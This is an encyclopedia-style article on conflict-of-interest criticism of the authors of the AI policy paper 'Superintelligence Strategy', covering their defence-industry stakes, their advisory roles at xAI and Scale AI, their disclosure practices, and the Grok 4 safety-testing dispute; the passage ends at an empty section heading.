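# Conflict-of-interest criticism of the authors of "Superintelligence Strategy"

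## The paper, its authors and what it disclosed

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) advised governments on how to prepare for AI far more capable than people. Critics objected that its authors had business or advisory ties to companies that could profit from the advice. A Gizmodo writer made an early version of this criticism in *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)*, pointing out that Schmidt and Wang were both building AI products for the defence sector and accusing them of "selling a vision of the world and their solutions".

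Gizmodo argued briefly that if AI is about to become all-powerful and dangerous, governments will want to buy from responsible suppliers, and the men giving the warning are suppliers. Critics had said much the same of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The article used the phrase "conflict of interest" in a sentence about military contractors in general, all of whom, Gizmodo wrote, have a reason to promote war. It did not mention Hendrycks, the paper's first author. At the end, the writer partly agreed with the paper, saying that sabotaging AI projects "might be a good thing" because it is hard to see how countries would ever agree to give up these weapons. Gizmodo doubted that superintelligence was near but otherwise said little against the paper's argument.

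### What the authors proposed

"Superintelligence Strategy" came out in the first week of March 2025, in a short version for general readers and a longer "expert version". Hendrycks and colleagues posted the expert version to arXiv, an open archive without peer review, on 7 March and revised it on 14 April. They define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They treat it like nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which has civilian uses but can also kill on a large scale. They see danger from rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control.

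"Superintelligence Strategy" begins with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building superintelligence may lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control and overpower its rivals, perhaps by finding their nuclear submarines and mobile launchers. Because rivals lose either way, they have reason to threaten sabotage beforehand, through covert operations that spoil training runs, cyberattacks on datacenters or, at the extreme, physical strikes. A state that expects this will hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build datacenters far from cities, allow some transparency into them, and stockpile cyberattacks that can disable a threatening project. For the same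 reason, they reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission proposed in 2024. Nolan (2025) led her Fortune report, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, with that rejection.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says in its abstract that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture", and its body first argues that MAIM is the default and then explains how to maintain it, although accounts of the paper tended to present MAIM only as a scheme that the three men wanted states to adopt. They were inconsistent about whether MAIM already existed. The paper's introduction describes such a form of deterrence as something that "could emerge". In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed published the same week, Hendrycks and Schmidt expected MAIM to "become the default regime". Two weeks later, on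 the podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said he was describing "where the world might be at later". This inconsistency matters for the conflict-of-interest charge because describing how states already behave sells nothing by itself, whereas maintaining the standoff requires spending on spying, cyberattack tools and monitoring, and somebody will receive that money.

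The second part, nonproliferation, is meant to limit what terrorists and other rogue actors can obtain. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories, and having chipmakers add a location feature to the chips' built-in software. They want AI companies to guard model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also call for safeguards against malicious use and for limits on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) that have advanced skills in virology or cyberattack.

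"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes chip controls aimed chiefly at smugglers and rogue actors, although they are easy to read as a plan to starve China of computing power. The authors compare the chips to uranium, which even hostile powers have a common interest in keeping from terrorists. Hendrycks and Schmidt gave the same reason in TIME when they called for stronger export controls, meaning government limits on which foreign buyers may have the chips. The paper also links chips to great-power rivalry. A figure in the chapter on competitiveness includes export controls, and elsewhere the authors suggest that a nation's power may come to depend on how many advanced chips it has.

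The competitiveness part of "Superintelligence Strategy" would direct public money to industry more openly than the other parts. Taiwan makes nearly all high-end chips, and many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within ten years in double digits. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that China spends the equivalent of the US CHIPS Act on its own chip industry every year. They therefore want chip factories at home, with subsidies to cover the higher cost. They also want more drone manufacturing, AI-enabled weapons, AI in military command and control with a human check on key decisions, easier immigration for AI scientists, and legal duties for AI agents. On domestic regulation, they recommend "light-touch legislation", such as mandatory testing and clearer liability, and reject both nationalisation and a pause. An AI company could accept most of these proposals, but so could many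 people with no stake in one.

### The authors in March 2025

Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit he had founded after his doctorate, and advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had a venture, White Stork, developing autonomous drones. Alexandr Wang was the founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which had just signed a contract with the US Department of Defense for AI agents to help with military planning.

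### What counts as a conflict of interest

Discussions of conflicts of interest usually start with a definition from medicine. The US Institute of Medicine's 2009 report, *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement or actions regarding a primary interest. The primary interest is what the person's role exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the soundness of research. A secondary interest can be money, promotion, reputation or loyalty to friends, and there is usually nothing wrong with having one.

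A cardiologist has a conflict of interest if she owns shares in a company that makes stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, and sits on the panel that decides when doctors should implant them. The conflict exists from the day she joins the panel, however she votes, even if she overcompensates by voting for fewer stents. Defining a conflict of interest by circumstances is practical because nobody needs to know her motives to establish that she has one.

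Bias, unlike a conflict of interest, is an actual tilt in judgement. The cardiologist who owns shares may be less biased than a colleague who owns none. Misconduct means breaking a rule, for example by inventing data or hiding the shares from a panel that requires members to declare them. A doctor who favours stents because the trials persuaded her has an opinion, which is not a conflict. If opinions counted as conflicts, everyone who had studied a subject would have one and the term would be useless.

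Her shares are a financial interest, as a salary, a consulting fee or a contract would be. Non-financial interests include a reputation staked on a theory, or devotion to a cause or an institution. These can influence judgment just as strongly, but they are hard to measure and nearly everyone has some, so disclosure rules concentrate on money. People call a conflict apparent when outsiders reasonably suspect an interest that doesn't exist. If the cardiologist had sold her shares years ago but the panel's website still listed them, her conflict would be only apparent.

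In a policy paper such as "Superintelligence Strategy", the primary interest is the soundness of the advice, because people who ask a government to rely on their judgement have taken on a role in which that comes first. Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks were not treating patients or holding public office when they wrote the paper, and they owed their readers no formal duty. But they offered advice on national security, and their allies pressed officials to act on it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* described the paper as "a call to action" and urged policymakers to put it into effect. Whether each author had an actual conflict depends on whether he stood to gain from this particular advice, and the answer may differ among the three.

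### What readers learned

The arXiv text lists three names without affiliations. Hendrycks and colleagues thank individuals in the acknowledgements, but they include no statement about funding or about competing interests, the usual heading for disclosing business ties. The paper contains no information about their businesses.

Publicity around the paper gave most readers some information about its authors' interests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* introduced Hendrycks as the Center's director, Schmidt as the "former Google CEO" and Wang as the "Scale AI CEO", and Nolan used the same descriptions in Fortune. These labels are accurate but not equally informative. Wang's names the company with the stake but omits the defence contracts. Schmidt's names a job he had already left and omits the drone venture he still had. Hendrycks's identifies him with a nonprofit, which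 most people would take as a sign of independence. In their op-ed, Hendrycks and Schmidt urged the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and step up domestic chip production, but mentioned no business ties. TIME's author page, *Dan Hendrycks*, gives only his post at the Center.

A careful reader could have pieced together more from the newsletter. In the same issue, the Center for AI Safety presented a test of AI honesty that it had produced with Scale AI, so the director's organisation and a co-author's company were research partners. Among the industry links, the Center also noted that xAI had released its Grok 3 model and a draft risk management framework, but it did not mention that Hendrycks advised xAI.

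Hendrycks mentioned his advisory role himself on 20 March. Kevin Frazier, the podcast's host, had introduced him as the Center's director and asked what responsibility AI companies bore. Hendrycks answered that basic safeguards were easy to add. He said in passing that he spoke as an adviser to a company the automatic transcript calls "XR", evidently xAI, and that "we have our risk management framework". The disclosure was relevant because he was judging how hard it is for companies like xAI to be safe, but it took up half a sentence in a long conversation and came about two weeks after the paper appeared.

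This was already public. An earlier TIME profile had reported that xAI made Hendrycks its safety adviser, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's own list of press coverage included an August 2024 item with a headline beginning "Elon Musk Adviser". Both count against any accusation that he hid the post. But disclosure also means telling readers of the work about the tie, because a reader may be a congressional aide with an hour to spare and no reason to look up old magazine profiles.

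The Action Fund's statement also raises a smaller question about whose paper this was. The fund twice attributes it to the Center for AI Safety, but on arXiv it looks like the work of three private individuals. It is normal for a policy paper to have an institutional sponsor with an advocacy arm, but the title page would ordinarily name that sponsor.

### The standard that applied

arXiv does not require authors to declare their interests. Hendrycks and colleagues had fields to fill in for the title, the authors, the abstract, comments and the subject, and none for funding or competing interests. Anyone who faults them for breaking the archive's rules is therefore mistaken.

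Other venues require more disclosure. medRxiv, a similar archive for medical research, requires statements on funding and competing interests with each submission, and leading medical journals share a form on which authors list payments, positions and shareholdings from the previous three years. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires accepted papers to declare both funding and competing interests, so the practice was familiar in Hendrycks's own field. Policy institutes follow no common code, but some, such as the Brookings Institution, print a note when a donor has a stake in an article's subject. Meeting these standards would have added perhaps a paragraph to the paper.

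In their chapter on legal frameworks, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an AI agent should owe its user the duties of a fiduciary, someone whom the law binds to act in another's interest. The agent should avoid self-dealing, should not serve conflicting interests, and should pass on pertinent information "without key omissions". The parallel with their own disclosure is loose, because the author of a policy paper is nobody's agent. Still, the three men plainly understood why a person taking advice would want to know whom else the adviser serves. When they revised the paper in April, more than a month after its release, they could have added a few lines about their own ties, but they did not.

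## Wang and Schmidt: defence business and the paper's advice

Gizmodo based its charge on Schmidt's drone company, White Stork, and Scale AI's new Pentagon contract. It left out Hendrycks, although he also had a tie to Scale. The site had already been suspicious of Schmidt in January 2024, when Forbes revealed White Stork. It noted then that he had led a national commission on AI, which predicted in 2021 that AI would transform every kind of warfare, and wrote that he now seemed to be "capitalizing on that vision".

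Others may well have made the same charge against the paper, but the clearest published version is one short article on a technology news site, and nobody prominent in AI policy put their name to it. Nolan covered the paper for Fortune without raising the authors' business ties. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote a long and often sceptical review that focused on whether the threat of sabotage would deter states. In January 2025, Wang had faced a milder form of the criticism over his lobbying. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported that some unnamed critics saw ideas like Wang's as "self-interested hype", but he thought it a huge mistake to see them that way.

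The charge holds only if each man had a stake, the paper's advice was likely to raise the value of that stake, and he gave the advice for that reason. Gizmodo offered evidence only that the stakes existed.

### Wang's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI prepares data for training AI models. Albergotti reported that it had hundreds of thousands of contractors around the world who could label and generate that data, and NBC San Diego listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta among its customers. Wang founded the company in 2016, at nineteen. By early 2025 it was worth about $14 billion and he was a billionaire. Scale is private and does not have to publish the size of his stake, but a founder's stake in a company of that value is a large financial interest.

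The Pentagon contract is for a system called Thunderforge. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, announced the award on 5 March 2025. DefenseScoop reported in *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) that the military wanted software that could process large amounts of information, draft operations plans and run automated wargames. Scale would supply the AI agents, Microsoft a language model, and the defence company Anduril its Lattice software, which combines data from drones and other sensors. The commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific would get the system first, and the others would get it later if it worked.

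Defense One (2025) noted that the value of the Thunderforge contract was undisclosed, but an anonymous source told NBC San Diego that it was "multimillion-dollar". Even tens of millions would be small compared with $14 billion, so the contract's main value to Scale was the further work it might bring. In *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Scale AI called the project the Defense Department's flagship programme for AI in military planning and operations.

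The paper is very unlikely to have helped Scale win the Defense Innovation Unit contract, because the unit had invited bids in 2024 and announced the winner in the week the paper came out. The paper could only have helped with later contracts.

Scale had other government work too. At an event on 1 May 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Wang said that Scale was working with the Pentagon's digital and AI office on a framework for testing AI systems (CSIS, *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025, transcript). His interviewer, Gregory Allen, who had once worked in that office, added that some of Scale's national security work was classified. Allen also mentioned the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, which had picked Scale in February as its first outside evaluator of AI models.

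Wang also lobbied publicly. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that "America must win the AI war". It directed readers to a letter, published by Scale AI, in which he made five requests. He wanted the government to spend more on AI and to divide the money as he said the leading technology companies did, with about 60% for computing power, 30% for data and 10% for algorithms. He said the government was putting roughly 90% into algorithms. He wanted every federal agency to have its data ready for AI by 2027. He also asked for a review of rules affecting the AI workforce, for cheap energy, and for regulation that would not slow companies down, with federal standards for testing AI systems. Scale sold data, data preparation and testing, so much of this would have created work for the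 company.

Wang took the "AI war" message to a technology conference in Doha in February, where, according to TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025), it set off a debate about who was really militarising AI. In April he asked Congress for a "national AI data reserve", and The Japan Times quoted a Republican congressman telling him that he was becoming a regular. Wang's business interest was clear in the January letter, which he signed as Scale's chief executive and ended by offering the company's help. The paper, published six weeks later, gave only his name.

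### Schmidt's drones and other investments

Gizmodo described Schmidt's business correctly but used an outdated name for it. UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt is Secretly Testing AI Military Drones*, a reprint of Forbes reporting, says the start-up renamed itself Project Eagle soon after Forbes exposed White Stork. DroneXL's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s Stealth Venture Accelerates Development* (2024) lists several linked companies, including Merops, Swift Beat and Volya Robotics, and notes that they made the venture hard to track. Readers of "Superintelligence Strategy" would therefore have had some trouble finding out what Schmidt owned.

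Schmidt's role was more visible by July 2025, when he signed an agreement with Ukraine's defence minister as chief executive of Swift Beat. The President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025) promised hundreds of thousands of drones that year and more in 2026. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media traced Swift Beat to Volya Robotics, an Estonian company whose sole beneficiary is Schmidt, and reported that Swift Beat had used the name White Stork for a time.

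Ukraine gets the drones at cost price, so the agreement does not quite look like profiteering. Selling at cost still pays for factories and gives the drones a combat record, which would help if other armies started buying, but any profit would come slowly.

Schmidt also had money in companies that build AI models. He invested early in Anthropic (2021) and the French developer Mistral (2023), and he backs start-ups through his venture firm, Innovation Endeavors. Gizmodo did not mention these investments, though they are relevant to more of the paper than the drone business is.

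### Who would gain from the advice

The recommendations of Hendrycks and colleagues would help some companies and cost others money:

| Recommendation | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Secure supply chains for drones | Schmidt's drone company and its American competitors | Chinese suppliers |
| AI in military command and control | Scale AI, Anduril, Microsoft | Sellers of older planning systems |
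| Tighter export controls on AI chips | American AI developers, and Scale through them | Chipmakers, Chinese developers |
| Mandatory testing of AI models | Companies that sell testing, including Scale | AI developers |
| Presumptive liability for misuse | Victims of misuse | AI developers |
| No government "Manhattan Project" | Developers that fear a state takeover | Companies that would have won its contracts |
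| Postponing superintelligence | Developers that are behind | Leading developers and their suppliers |
| A possible tax on AI services | The public purse | Companies that sell AI services |

The conflict-of-interest charge fits the paper's military advice best. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends secure drone supply chains, and Schmidt makes drones. It also recommends using AI in command and control, and Thunderforge, a project of Wang's company, is a planning system for military commands. If the US government followed this advice, both men's companies would be obvious bidders. However, thezvi thought that the military and economic suggestions should be "entirely uncontroversial" and that the chapter containing them felt "somewhat tacked on", which is some reason to doubt that the authors wrote the paper for the sake of that chapter. But the chapter could also feel tacked on because an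 author wanted to include a cause of his own.

Chip controls would do less for Scale than one might suppose. Scale doesn't make chips. It would benefit if the controls held back Chinese developers and left more business to the American companies that buy its data. Wang's own lobbying gives little sign that he was after this. He did not mention export controls in his January letter, and when Allen asked him about them in May he called the topic complicated. Chinese labs with far fewer chips had matched the best American models, Wang said, and the United States had perhaps "simplified the problem too much" by assuming that whoever won on computing power would win altogether. Algorithms and data mattered too. (In January he had put more weight on computing power, telling Albergotti that it would be directly related to the strength of a country's AI.)

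A seller of data could be expected to argue this way, but the argument fits poorly with the paper Wang had just signed. Hendrycks and colleagues put chips at the centre of their plan and observe that AI companies spend far more on computing power than on data. Wang's data reserve is not among their main proposals, where one would expect to find it if he had slanted the paper in his company's favour.

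The advice to make testing mandatory served Wang's interests, although it would burden AI developers. His company, Scale, was already designing tests for the Pentagon and evaluating models for the AI Safety Institute, and a legal duty to test would bring it more customers.

Presumptive liability is harder to explain as self-interest. A court would presume that the developer is responsible for the harm unless the developer shows otherwise, and Schmidt had invested in two developers that such a rule could hurt. The limits on open-weight models with dangerous skills were also awkward for him, since Mistral had made its name with models that anyone could download. Nolan noted that Schmidt had called in January for American investment in open-source AI. The tax on AI services is weaker evidence against self-interest, because Hendrycks and colleagues only raise it as an option for governments.

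"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a Manhattan Project for AI, which would have brought public money to the industry. The congressional commission that proposed the project wanted multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and datacenter companies, which would have included Scale's customers and quite possibly Scale. But a state project might also have taken over private companies or told them what to build, so some developers would have been glad to see the idea fail.

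Postponing superintelligence would cost the industry most of all, but not much straight away. Hendrycks and colleagues leave companies free to keep selling ordinary AI products, and a company can agree to postpone something it cannot yet build without losing any revenue that year.

It also matters how likely the government was to follow each recommendation. In March 2025, Washington was unlikely to adopt a new tax or a tough liability rule for AI companies, but likely to support drones and military AI. Gizmodo itself expected Schmidt's warnings to have little effect, because Trump was dropping his predecessor's AI safety guidelines. An author who expects nobody to impose costs on his industry can recommend them at little risk to himself, and doing so makes him look more impartial. This is the best objection to treating the unwelcome recommendations as proof that the authors were disinterested,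 though it does not show that Wang or Schmidt reasoned this way.

### Did the stakes explain the advice?

Where advice and interest match, the order of events can help show which came first. By 2021, before the drone company existed, Schmidt's commission was telling the government to prepare for AI in warfare, so he did not adopt that view in order to sell drones. The order is not entirely clear, because he was already investing in AI companies while he chaired the commission.

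Wang said at CSIS that he took on military work, though his investors were sceptical and some employees left over it, because he had visited Chinese AI companies and found all of them working on facial recognition and surveillance. He said this convinced him that American companies had a "moral imperative" to help their own side. Allen recalled that the conventional wisdom then was that the Pentagon was a terrible customer and that a company working for it would lose money and its best people. If that is right, Wang acted out of conviction before the work looked profitable. But this was his own version, and he was telling it to a friendly audience. He mentioned that Thunderforge had grown partly out of work Scale did with CSIS.

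Wang and Schmidt may each have entered the defence business and given the paper's advice because of the same belief. Someone who expects AI to transform war might start a company and write a paper for that reason. He would still have a conflict of interest, because his financial stake in the belief gives him more reason to resist evidence against it. The paper also has three authors, so it is hard to know who proposed any one recommendation.

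Wang's other statements are harder to explain than his contracts. In January he wanted America to win an "AI war" and told Albergotti, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." In March he put his name to a warning that a bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage. The two positions can be reconciled by distinguishing leadership from dominance, as the paper does when it recommends both competitiveness and deterrence. Still, a reader of Wang's advertisement would not have expected him to publish the paper soon afterward, and if he was using the paper to promote Scale, its message undercut his own advertising.

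### Replies and later events

It is unclear whether either man ever answered Gizmodo. Wang had a chance to respond at CSIS two months after the article, but neither the criticism nor the paper, which opposes a Manhattan Project for AI, came up. He said people in Washington kept comparing the scale of AI to that of the Manhattan Project, and that he could tell them he had grown up in Los Alamos, where the original project built the bomb. He also urged the Pentagon to build department-wide data and model infrastructure, which is close to what Scale sells.

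In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion, roughly double its value when the paper appeared. Wang left to run Meta's AI work but kept a seat on Scale's board, and he was still Meta's AI chief in late 2026. The deal is poor evidence about his motives in March 2025, because Meta wanted talent and data regardless of the paper's advice. But it changes what he stands to lose, since he now runs Meta Superintelligence Labs and postponing superintelligence would hold back his own employer.

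Scale's military business kept growing after he left. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had awarded the company $500 million to help sift data and support decisions, five times the size of a deal from September 2025. Wang gains through whatever shares he kept. The money pays for the kind of work Hendrycks and colleagues recommended, but the Pentagon was already paying Scale for such work when they published, so it is hard to credit the paper with the increase.

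## Hendrycks: advisory roles without equity

Unlike Wang and Schmidt, Hendrycks had almost no money at stake. When the paper appeared, he was advising two AI companies, including Wang's. They paid him a total of $13 a year, and he owned no shares in either.

### The two posts

Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI in July 2023, the month Elon Musk launched the company. Peters and Roth (2023), in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*, reported the appointment for The Verge. According to TIME, his Center's newsletter had recently warned that a new Musk company would increase competition between AI developers and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then made the first contact with xAI, emailing a senior employee to ask how the company planned to handle safety, and this led to his recruitment. He told TIME that he stood by the warning, but that he expected xAI to become a "top-tier"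 company because of Musk's wealth and would rather advise it than not. He said he took $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest.

Hendrycks's advisory role at Scale AI became public in November 2024, four months before the paper, when it appeared on his LinkedIn profile. He told Fortune that he had been working with Scale on research and model evaluation for about a year, had no equity, and was paid "12x my xAI role", which came to $12 a year (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*). Wikipedia's article on him still gave the Scale salary as one dollar in March 2026. The mistake may come from confusing Scale with xAI, or from $12 a year being a dollar a month.

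He still advised xAI when the paper came out. A Singapore government page dated 26 April 2025, less than two weeks after he and his co-authors revised the paper, calls him "AI Safety Advisor, xAI" and mentions the $1 salary. An undated profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, names both companies. It is unclear whether he still holds either post in late 2026. Wikipedia described the xAI role in the present tense in March 2026. The Center's press releases give only his directorship, but this is poor evidence that he has resigned, because the Center's newsletter also left out his advisory work in March 2025.

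### Gray Swan and SB 1047

People who follow AI policy mostly judge Hendrycks's independence by an earlier dispute, over the California bill SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe and to have outside auditors check them. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm helped draft the bill and co-sponsored it.

On 19 July 2024 Pirate Wires (2024), a news site covering technology and politics, reported that one of the bill's sponsors "could have a significant conflict of interest". Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which had launched publicly three days earlier. Pirate Wires called it an AI safety compliance company and said its tools seemed well suited to producing the auditing data the bill would require. If the bill passed, developers would have to buy products like those of Gray Swan, which Hendrycks partly owned.

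Gray Swan (2024) replied six days later. It took no position on the bill, it said, and it was not and would never be "an AI compliance auditing company". It sold security products to developers of every size, and its business did not depend on the bill. The company nevertheless announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole financial stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. (The statement called him an adviser throughout, while Pirate Wires called him a co-founder and Goldman an investor.)

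Pirate Wires had a point under the Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict of interest, because Hendrycks's group was sponsoring a safety law while he owned part of a safety business. Gray Swan could have gained from the bill without being an auditor, since developers facing new legal duties are likely to spend more on security in general. The promise to stay out of auditing answered only the accusation about auditing, but divestment also answered the broader concern about security spending. Critics can fairly say that Hendrycks divested only after the press noticed, although it noticed within days of the launch and he acted within a week, while the bill was still before the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so no one, including Gray Swan, ever sold a product to help developers comply with it.

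Hendrycks gave up a stake in Gray Swan and says he also turned down about $20 million in xAI equity. Supporters of the bill came to regard him as incorruptible, but some confused the two and put the equity he had given up at about $20 million. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less.

If Hendrycks's account is right, his refusal of $20 million is very good evidence that money does not sway him much. Someone who turns down that much is not going to slant a policy paper for $13. But the account rests on his own word, and it is evidence only about money. People who refuse a fortune usually care more about something else, which in his case is probably influence over how AI develops.

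### Interests that remain without pay

Hendrycks had at least three non-financial interests in March 2025: access to powerful people, standing in his field, and joint work with a company he advised.

Hendrycks got access mainly through Musk, who endorsed SB 1047 while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Outsiders don't know how much Hendrycks influenced that endorsement, but it shows why a safety campaigner might want to advise xAI even without pay. If a campaigner harshly criticised xAI in public, Musk might stop listening to him, and he would have less influence over a company he thinks dangerous. He would therefore have a reason to stay quiet even if he cared only about safety.

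The companies also gained from the arrangement. Goldman thought that Hendrycks would bring Scale connections throughout the AI industry and might strengthen its ties to the incoming Trump administration, because he was close to Musk. Some online critics argue that Musk appointed him to make xAI look responsible. That may have been Musk's motive, but it isn't evidence about Hendrycks's judgement, since a company can benefit from an adviser's good reputation while the adviser says exactly what he thinks.

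The joint research is Hendrycks's closest tie to Wang. Hendrycks created Humanity's Last Exam, a test of about 2,500 questions written by experts to be hard for the best AI models, and his Center produced it with Scale AI. Scale sponsored prizes of up to $5,000 for the best questions, but it is unclear who paid for the rest of the work. The exam became one of the standard tests of AI models, which helped both partners' reputations. xAI's launch publicity for Grok 4 in July 2025, quoted in the blog post *Grok 4 Various Things*, cited the exam to support calling the model "the world's smartest artificial intelligence". Hendrycks therefore advised both the company advertising with the test and the company that had helped make it. xAI's use of the exam was not unusual, however, since its competitors also quoted their scores on it.

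A person with these interests might be expected to go easy on AI companies and to get along with Wang. Hendrycks chose Wang as a co-author, and their year of shared research probably played a part in that. It is harder to tell whether he went easy on the companies. In their summary, Hendrycks and colleagues write mildly that AI companies "can be incentivized" to adopt safeguards against misuse, but elsewhere they recommend mandatory testing and liability.

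Some of the paper's outlook predates his work with Scale. In the 2023 profile he told TIME that the most dangerous competition would be between militaries, and that the corporate labs were "potentially a bit of a distraction". He estimated an 80% chance that an international AI arms race would end in a catastrophe killing most or all of humanity. A strategy paper about rival states follows naturally from those views. He was already advising xAI by then, and the idea that companies are a distraction suits a company's adviser, but someone trying to make the industry look good would be unlikely to give an 80% estimate.

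### The Grok 4 dispute

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it faced criticism over safety, the subject on which Hendrycks advised it. Critics of unpaid advisers worry about this kind of situation. xAI released the model without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests and dangers. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that included being open about how it assessed risk. Shortly before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler in public.

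A writer on the forum LessWrong then said that xAI had not done any "dangerous capability evals", which test whether a model could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Hendrycks denied the claim on X.

Press accounts differ on what Hendrycks denied. Nolan reports that he denied the company had done "no safety testing". Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, quotes him as calling it "false" that xAI had done no dangerous capability evals, which is a much narrower denial. It is fairer to judge him by his own words. A capability test measures what a model could do in the wrong hands. A company can run one, get an alarming result and release the model anyway, without adding safeguards. Hendrycks gave no results, so outsiders could not tell whether xAI had done that.

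Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing documentation "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the company's conduct "completely irresponsible". Both men worked for xAI's competitors, and Barak mentioned this in the same post, adding that "it's not about competition". Their conflict of interest barely weakened their main complaint, because anyone could check that xAI had published no system card. Hendrycks was asking people to take his word about tests that nobody outside the company had seen, so his tie to xAI mattered more, even though he earned a dollar a year and they drew salaries.

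xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, some six weeks after the launch. It covers the model's potential for abuse, its worrying tendencies, and its "dual-use" capabilities, meaning knowledge that could serve peaceful or harmful ends. This makes Hendrycks's denial more believable, since xAI evidently could test for dangerous capabilities and did. But the card describes the company's "current" methods, so it does not settle what xAI had tested before the July launch, which was the point in dispute.

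The episode also undercut Hendrycks's remark on Frazier's podcast in March that basic safeguards were easy, which he had supported by mentioning xAI's risk management framework. xAI had published a draft of the framework on 10 February and promised to update it within three months, but the update had still not appeared when Grok 4 came out, five months after the draft. His remark would have given listeners a better impression of xAI than its record deserved.

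xAI brought out a new framework in August. In it the company claimed that its security was good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* found this implausible. It noted that on the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok, and that a week later Musk said an engineer had taken all of its code.

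None of this proves that loyalty biased Hendrycks's judgement. If he knew that xAI had run the tests, the accusation was false and he was right to correct it. He may have been bound to keep the results confidential. He may also have pressed privately for a system card, which an adviser cannot make a company publish. Yet he corrected the one point on which xAI's critics had gone too far and, in the remarks that Nolan and Al-Sibai quote, did not address their main complaint. Loyalty would explain this, but so would a concern for accuracy combined with a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders cannot tell which it was, and that is a real drawback of advising a company while running an independent safety group.

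### His ties and the paper's advice

Hardly anyone seems to have cited these advisory roles in criticizing "Superintelligence Strategy". Bloggers and people on social media have complained in general terms about Hendrycks's work for xAI, but no well-known critic appears to have connected it with the paper's recommendations. The Gray Swan accusation came eight months before the paper and concerned a bill, so it shouldn't be counted as criticism of the paper. It does explain why his friends consider the question of his integrity settled and his opponents don't.

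A critic could link some of the paper's recommendations to companies Hendrycks advised. A duty to test models would suit Scale. Gray Swan sells protection against the misuse of AI, which the paper wants AI companies to adopt more widely, so if Hendrycks was still its unpaid adviser in March 2025, the advice favoured that company too. The advice was mixed for xAI. Export controls on chips would hamper its Chinese competitors, but xAI was plainly not good at testing models or strictly protecting their weights, and a law requiring both would have cost it money and embarrassment, which makes them strange recommendations if Hendrycks was trying to help the company.

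Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, arguably had more to gain than any of the companies. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. In June 2026 the Center opened a Frontier Security Institute in Washington to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress (*CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). Devin Kim, the Center's new president, had worked at Scale before xAI. The more officials accept the paper's view of AI, the more work such an institute has, though any advocacy group benefits in the same way when its views gain support.

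In November 2026, Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced AI models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. Max Hodak, a fellow panelist, objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hendrycks's position had changed considerably since "Superintelligence Strategy", which said that voluntary pauses by the industry could not change the race between governments. A pause would also stop xAI from training its next model, so someone anxious to please the company would not call for one. His call is weaker evidence of his thinking in March 2025, because by November 2026 AI had become far more powerful and he may no longer have been advising xAI.

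## From conflict of interest to capture

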